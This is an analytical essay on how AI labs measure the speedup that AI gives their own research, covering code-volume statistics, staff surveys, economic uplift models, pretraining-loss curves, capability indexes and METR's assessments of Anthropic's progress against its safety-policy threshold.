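Anthropic reported that its engineers added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its research staff estimated in March that AI had raised their output about fourfold. In August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research as a whole by less than a factor of two. These figures can all be true because writing code is only part of research and some code is worth far more than the rest. Using the code figure to measure the speedup in research would overstate it more than twentyfold.

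Most of the figures come from two documents. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic's in-house institute, has data up to the second quarter of 2026. The newer code figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Europa Press summarises in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

| Figure | Period | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
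| Over 90% | September 2026 | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote |
| 8 times | April to June 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Over 45 times | July to September 2026 | Average daily code contributed per engineer, compared with 2024 |
| 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with AI, compared with none |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led |

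### Claude's share of the code

The 80% figure covers only lines that Anthropic merged into production and could attribute to Claude. Before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

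Anthropic's leaders had already estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, but they included scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used this looser figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In January, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%" across the company (Fortune, 2026).

Claude's share depends heavily on which code is counted. Suppose an engineer merges 1,000 lines in a week, 800 of them written by Claude, and also has Claude write 2,000 lines of throwaway scripts. Claude wrote 80% of her merged code but 93% of all her code. The September figure refers to "code contributions", so if Anthropic now includes scripts and experiments, the share may not have risen since May.

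### From 8 to 45 times

The essay includes a chart of code per person by quarter. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reads it as 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Those are increases of 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold. Going from 8 to 45 in the next quarter would be an increase of 5.6-fold. Newer models could account for some of this, but Anthropic also described the two figures differently, and each difference could matter:

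- **Who counts.** The chart divides code by active contributors, meaning anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. The prospectus divides it by engineers. Suppose that in 2024 a company had 100 engineers who each merged 100 lines a day. They now merge 800 each, and so do 100 people in sales and operations who build their own tools with Claude. Code per contributor has risen eightfold, but if the company divides all the code by the number of engineers, the rise is sixteenfold.
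- **What counts.** The essay counts lines merged. The prospectus refers to the volume of code contributed to the codebase, which may or may not be the same thing.
- **Which year it starts from.** The essay compares the second quarter with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. This can't explain much of the jump. Even if Anthropic had used the end of 2025 as its baseline, when output was already 2.5 times the old level, the eightfold figure would amount to 20 times the 2024 level.

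The published wording doesn't make clear whether the definition changed. Anthropic could resolve this by recalculating the second-quarter figure with the method it used for the third. Until it does, it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 8 and 45 as one quarter's growth.

Both figures are also averages, although the essay attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer". If nine out of ten engineers write five times as much code as before and the tenth uses many agents to write 405 times as much, the average is 45 times as much. METR found a less extreme example among its own staff, where the person with the largest time saving ran far more agents at once than anyone else.

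The figures for Claude's share and for total volume don't contradict each other. In the second quarter, the volume per engineer was eight times its 2024 level, and at most 20% of it came from sources other than Claude. Those sources therefore contributed up to 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. If that amount stayed the same while the total rose to 45 times the 2024 level, Claude's share would be about 96%, which is compatible with "over 90%".

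An engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now merge 4,500, which is too much for anyone to read closely. Reading it all in an eight-hour day would mean getting through more than nine lines a minute without a break. Anthropic reports that human review had already become a bottleneck at eight times the old volume. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic examined past failures of claude.ai and calculated that this reviewer could have stopped roughly a third of the bugs responsible. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as human code.

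Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which makes deliberate padding less likely than at the companies with leaderboards.

### What the research staff estimated

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. They compared how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, with how much they would have produced without AI. They were supposed to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The restriction is sensible, since it excludes work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but without AI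 nobody would have done it.

Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. It cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, and suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about the question.

The bottleneck calculation gives another reason for caution. To do the same work four times as fast, a researcher must cut the time it takes by three-quarters. If she used to spend half her time coding and AI makes that ten times as fast, the rest of her work must become 2.5 times as fast. AI could plausibly speed up data analysis and writing by that much, but probably not meetings or waiting for an experiment to finish.

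METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinion. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. Asking 130 people helps with the sample size, but it can't correct an error that most respondents share.

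### How Anthropic rated the work that Claude leads

In September, Campbell (2026) reported the newest of these measures in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, the 26% figure is an estimate for August based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The share was under 1% in February.

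Claude may be generous when it rates its own work. The essay describes a different study in which Anthropic tested for this. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge doesn't automatically favour models, but also that the 64% depends heavily on picking moments when people went wrong. Anthropic could check how far to trust the 26% by having people rate a sample of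 the same work.

Even a perfectly rated share would not measure speed. Suppose a lab's researchers lead 100 projects, and Claude starts 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26%, but the original 100 are no further along. If Claude instead takes over 26 of the original 100, its share is also 26%, but people have more time for the other 74 and could finish everything up to 1.35 times as fast.

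Anthropic's other research results come from controlled tests of Claude. In one test, the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the target performance gap, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. These tests are good evidence that Claude can do well-defined research tasks very quickly, but they don't show how much of Anthropic's research consists of such tasks.

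### Three kinds of uplift

Much of the confusion about these figures comes from using the word "uplift" for three different quantities:

- *Coding uplift* is how much more code a person writes in an hour of coding.
- *Researcher uplift* is how much more a researcher gets done overall, including choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues.
- *Overall research speedup* is how much faster the lab's AI improves because of AI. It is usually the smallest, because research also depends on having enough computing power to run the experiments.

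Kwa defines researcher uplift as the equivalent of making every researcher faster at everything, rather than hiring more researchers. The difference matters when each experiment depends on the last one. Ten researchers who work twice as fast can finish a chain of such experiments in about half the time, but hiring ten more people may hardly reduce the time needed.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

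Kwa tries to work out researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code. His basic model treats research as a combination of two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is

*U* = *M*^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, so *U* = 8^0.5, or about 2.83. If AI also raised the output of other work by a factor of 1.3, *U* would be 3.22.

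This is higher than the bottleneck calculation's limit, which is a twofold gain for someone who spends half her time coding. That calculation assumes she does the same work as before, while Kwa's model assumes she can change how she works. If experiments take little effort to code, she might run ten versions of one instead of spending a week working out which version is best, so that extra code replaces some of her thinking.

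How easily code can replace other work is uncertain. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work to be useful. The basic model assumes a value of 1, and higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily. With *g* for coding uplift, the general model is

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

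When code output has risen eightfold, σ hardly affects the estimated uplift. If σ is 0.5, extra code isn't worth much on its own, so researchers move their time to other work. They would spend only 17% of their time coding, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and their uplift would be 2.75. If σ is 2, extra code is worth much more, so they would spend 83% of their time coding. AI would then have to make coding only 4.8 times as fast, and their uplift would be 2.91. A higher σ makes each extra line more valuable, but it also means that AI must have saved less time on each line, and the two effects nearly cancel.

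They cancel almost exactly when *M* is about 7.4. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ changes the logarithm of *U* by approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (change in σ)

The bracket is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure of *M* = 8 happens to be close to this point, where σ matters least, and gives a bracket of only 0.08.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa bases on what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift falls to 1.87 with β at 0.3, close to what developers at SAP reported, and rises to 4.29 with β at 0.7. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about β and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

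### When more code isn't more research

The model also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. This is probably its weakest assumption, and Kwa considers three ways it could be wrong.

The first is verbosity. Using METR's 2025 trial, Kwa estimates that AI made code 1.83 times as long, though this central estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for it would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. He also applies the correction to a version of the model in which AI helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

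Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Claude was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he doesn't think later models are much wordier. But he warns that if code comes too fast for researchers to read, they will stop noticing the bloat.

People may also write code that is barely useful. Staff at METR have had AI build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless. If AI makes something 25 times as fast to produce and a researcher still thinks it worth her time, it must be at least 1/25 as valuable, per hour it would have taken by hand, as the code she would otherwise have written. This assumes that she spends her time sensibly.

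Kwa's third concern is that people may code with AI more than their research needs, because it can be fun or convenient or because company policy encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI makes coding faster.

Overall, Kwa thinks researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. His colleague Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of 1.6.

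Rush's discounts are guesses, but so is the assumption that they are close to 1. Anthropic has the data to estimate them more precisely. It could, for instance, sample merged changes and check how many were used in a later experiment. A reader of Kwa's note described a similar problem in product development, where people can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

### From researchers to the whole lab

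To get from researcher uplift to overall research speedup, Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and the lab has the same computing power, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the speed through AI alone, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

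A lab can therefore truthfully report that its researchers do more than twice as much while its overall speedup is still below 2. Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because computing power is also growing. If computing power triples in a year, that alone raises research speed by a factor of about 1.6. If it grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5, the lab would be moving about five times as fast, with AI assistance accounting for only a factor of two.

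The exponents are also assumptions. For a lab whose researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips, the compute exponent would be higher and the speedup from AI would be smaller.

### Repeating the calculation with 45

Kwa wrote his note before Anthropic published the newer figure. The same equations, with β still at 0.5, give the following results for a 45-fold rise in code.

| σ | Coding uplift | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift if code rose 8-fold | Researcher uplift if code rose 45-fold | Overall speedup if code rose 45-fold |
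|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 2.75 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 2.91 | 12.2 | 4.0 |

The coding uplift and time shares in the table are for the 45-fold rise. The estimates of researcher uplift now differ by a factor of more than three, so they are no longer robust. The bracketed term in the sensitivity formula has grown from 0.08 to 3.4, so the result is about 40 times as sensitive to σ near σ = 1.

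Anthropic could learn more from a simple survey of how its researchers spend their working hours than from a more precise count of their code. A 550-fold coding uplift is hard to believe, and so is a lab where researchers spend 96% of their time coding. The model gives a researcher uplift of about 5.6 if they spend 30% of their time coding and about 8.1 if they spend 70%.

The value of a line matters even more at this volume. Rush's rough discounts, a factor of three in total, would reduce the 45-fold rise to 15-fold. Researcher uplift would then be between 3.2 and 4.7 for the same three values of σ, and the overall speedup between 1.9 and 2.3. But those discounts were for the second quarter. If engineers now merge several times as much code and read a smaller share of it, the right discount is probably larger. The 45-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether Anthropic's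 research has doubled in speed, even though it is much larger than the eightfold figure.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic has a formal reason to ask this question because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research. One way to meet the threshold is to make as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the earlier pace. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

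In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that it was "well short" of such a doubling and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa thinks this is consistent with his estimate because the two measure different things. Code data from the first quarter, the latest complete quarter at that point, support his view. That quarter's 5.8-fold rise in code gives a researcher uplift of 2.4 and an overall speedup of about 1.6, before any discount for verbose or barely useful code.

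By August, the estimate was much closer to a factor of two. Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This is consistent with the public statement, but most readers would probably imagine a lower figure.

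METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024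 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This is better evidence about research speed than any count of code, because it measures whether the models improved, but it has serious limits. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most benchmark tasks have clear answers, so a model could improve quickly on them without improving as much at messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

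METR's figure also covers a whole year, and for most of that year Anthropic's engineers were producing far less than 45 times their old volume of code. Models also take time to train, so research from the third quarter may not yet have affected any scores. The table's middle estimate, an overall speedup of 2.8 in the third quarter, would therefore be compatible with METR's 1.9.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. He reasons that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy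 more computing power for their experiments.

Greenblatt's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments. Research becomes twice as fast, but without the extra computing power it would have become only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. AI's direct contribution is therefore a little under half of the gain. But if Anthropic bought the computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, we could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a government deciding whether to limit computing power, and he thinks the result favours that kind of rule.

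On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than what it observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

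Anthropic relies on forecasts because much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores start rising faster, the research behind them is already finished. In the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

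## Pretraining loss as a measure of research speed

Besides tracking what researchers do through code counts and staff polls, an AI lab can measure what their research produces, which is mostly better models. In November 2026 OpenAI published one such measure, a record of its pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. The loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but it is hard to tell how much AI assistants contributed, because bigger training runs and ordinary human research also lower the loss.

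### How pretraining loss works

A lab first trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which later training turns into an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The tester repeats this for every token and averages the results. Here are two imaginary models predicting the same three tokens:

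| Correct token | Probability, old model | Loss | Probability, new model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 55% | 0.60 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Third | 40% | 0.92 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Average loss | | 1.00 | | 0.77 |

OpenAI's real figures are close to these. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and at about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. This means the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Labs often report this as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

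Loss is much harder to game than a code count. Researchers can't lower it just by writing longer code, splitting up their changes or running more agents, because the model has to get better at predicting the same test text. A lab could still fool itself by letting the test text leak into the training data, or by training on a lot of very similar text.

### OpenAI's record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. He wants labs to use loss as a shared measure when they set safety standards. The record runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training.

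The loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The loss then dropped from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Some of this shape could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz relays a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a piece of code add up to 90. If the old tokenizer splits the code into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 95 longer tokens, the average is 0.95, although the model predicts the code just as well. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were, and some of the progress in 2024 would be missing from the record. But this would not explain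 the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

### METR's sevenfold figure

Two days after OpenAI's post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. It plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and, leaving out the internal model, fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The bend fell in February 2026. The loss was falling by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one.

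The ratio depends heavily on the slow period. Loss fell from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, an average of about 0.06 a year, and the 2026 rate is less than three times that. The ratio is also based on about a dozen models, and on their release dates rather than their training dates. If OpenAI began releasing models sooner after training, the line would look steeper even if research had not sped up.

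Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computing power increases, predict that a lab whose compute grows by the same factor every year will see smaller and smaller reductions in loss. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant share of the loss that better training could still eliminate. If that avoidable loss is 0.40 and each tenfold increase removes 10% of what remains, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.040 and the second by 0.036.

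Under the same law, making the fall 7.1 times as steep requires raising the yearly growth factor of "effective compute" to the power of at least 7.1. Effective compute combines compute and better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed counts as a doubling. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing threefold a year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold, 18-fold growth would be enough, and a lab that had neglected pretraining could plausibly manage that for a year. So the sevenfold figure probably reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining improved before 2026 as well as how much it improved afterwards.

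### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that it didn't need to. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had for a series of larger training runs. gw isn't certain of this, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

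The numbers make this plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model, and they cluster around threefold a year. At that rate, two years of research gives a ninefold gain. If OpenAI applied it all at once and also used five times as much compute, effective compute would jump 45-fold without any help from AI.

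The timing also makes it less likely that AI caused the first part of the fall. A major training run takes three or four months by outside estimates, so a model released in February or March 2026 probably began training in 2025, when AI research assistants were much weaker. The later models are a better test. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. If AI assistants are the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper.

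Model size may explain another part. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. So OpenAI had already reached that loss, mostly by making a model bigger. Better training data could matter too. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one source of unglamorous gains, and a larger share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than on ordinary prose.

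OpenAI also chose what to publish and when. It had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief, and released it in a year when the curve was steep. A company calling for limits on AI has a reason to publish a steep curve, although Pachocki points out that publishing also helps OpenAI's competitors. Curves from other labs would help, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's on 4 December. Each lab uses its own code as the test, so readers can't compare the levels, but they can compare when the curves bend. Bends in the same months at every lab would suggest a shared cause, such as better AI tools, while bends at different times would suggest causes specific to each lab's history.

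The labs already have, or could collect, most of the evidence that would separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Loss plotted against compute, which Raschka has asked for; if compute is the cause, the new models lie on the old curve |
| Larger models | A comparison of old and new models of the same size |
| Better training data | Loss on prose and on other companies' code, plus small models trained on old and new data with the same method |
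| Ideas people already had | Dated records of when researchers first proposed and tested each improvement |
| AI research assistants | Records of which improvements AI found, and trials that give some researchers an older assistant |
| Changes in measurement | New scores for every model on a larger test text, calculated per character instead of per token |

Even these records would leave an attribution problem. If an AI assistant runs 200 experiments to test a researcher's idea, the idea is hers, but without the assistant she might have needed another year to show that it worked.

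### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second measure

Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so it leaves out gains from later training. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and taught o1 to reason at length before answering. A lab that tracked only loss would have concluded that its research had stalled during one of its most productive periods.

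This is also Kaplan's main worry about using loss as a limit. Labs would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). It is unclear whether the leading labs' models follow the same pattern.

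The Epoch Capabilities Index covers both kinds of training because it scores finished models. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. So scores on the index began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing.

In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but the Epoch index and METR's own index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note from 5 December that tries to explain the difference. METR offers only the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

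The index is too imprecise to detect a speedup over a few months. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, a gain of about 18 points a year. But each score has a margin of error, and comparing opposite ends of the two ranges gives rates from 5 to 33 points a year. This exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, since the two models may share some of the same errors, but several models over a longer period are better evidence than two.

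A point on the index isn't a fixed amount of ability either. The statistical model behind the index determines how far apart the scores are, so "twice as fast" on this scale need not mean twice as much useful progress. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception used WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no external tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is getting harder at METR too.

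A bend in the index is no easier to explain than a bend in the loss. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous blogger, compares the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first speedup, because agents were not good enough yet. The second may simply have happened because reinforcement learning arrived later at Anthropic. This is a strong objection to treating Anthropic's speedup as proof that AI is accelerating its research, though similar bends can have different causes.

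### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", nevertheless estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The group combines METR's estimate of a roughly twofold total speedup (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising) with METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

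Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives 1.74, which is close to the project's figure. The same calculation shows how much the answer depends on the inputs:

| Total speedup at Anthropic | AI's part if its share is 50% | AI's part if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment prevent outsiders from properly checking either input. There is also some doubt about the total, because dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a one-time jump from the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the scores well.

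The estimate strongly affected the project's forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasts had barely changed. Even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They name METR's report as the biggest reason, so their forecast does not independently confirm that AI caused the acceleration.

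Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the estimate gives AI too much credit because Anthropic probably also bought more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped researchers no more than before.

Tadepalli also distrusts the staff reports that make a large AI effect look believable. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's researchers reported how much AI sped up their work, and the figure reached 12-fold in October. METR considers these polls very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier used a 7-fold figure to explain most of the acceleration, but now finds even that implausible because of what it implies about staffing. Output usually grows more slowly than headcount. If four times as many researchers get results twice as fast, then making researchers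 seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many of them. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models.

OpenAI asked its researchers about a trade-off of this kind, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, the newest AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

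The survey's question is much better than asking people to estimate a speedup multiple, because they have to consider what they would lose. But it compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be nearly 2-fold. The survey also covers OpenAI, while the 1.7-fold estimate is for Anthropic, where AI may help more.

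Google DeepMind's recent progress is another reason for doubt. Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models to help with research, but DeepMind's new Gemini models have largely caught up on public benchmarks. If AI assistance were the main driver of progress, a lab with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. But outsiders don't know how good DeepMind's internal models are, and the lab may have caught up by spending more on computing power.

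## Whether fast adoption inside an AI lab would show in these measures

Suppose two AI labs adopt AI research assistants equally quickly, but only one gets more research done. A measure that gives the same result for both labs can't show whether the assistants helped.

### Two invented labs

Suppose Labs A and B each employ 500 researchers, and over one year the share who use AI assistants every day rises from 10% to 90% in both. In Lab A, each researcher's real output doubles. In Lab B, researchers write eight times as much code but get no more research done, because their programs are longer than necessary and much of the extra code goes into dashboards and repeated checks that don't affect any decisions. Neither lab hires anyone or buys more chips.

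Lab A's researchers write more code too. In Kwa's basic model, if researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, a doubling of output goes with a fourfold rise in code. The table uses this fourfold rise and assumes that code changes stay the same size and that researchers merge them all.

| Measure | Lab A (research output doubles) | Lab B (research output stays the same) |
|---|---|---|
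| DORA metrics | Little change, because most research code never reaches production | Little change, because dashboards and one-off checks don't reach production either |
| SPACE survey | Satisfaction and activity rise, because researchers get more results with less tedious work | Satisfaction and activity rise, because coding takes less effort and people do more of it |
| Authoring time per change | Falls to about a quarter, because the same coding hours produce four times as many changes | Falls to about an eighth, because the same coding hours produce eight times as many changes |
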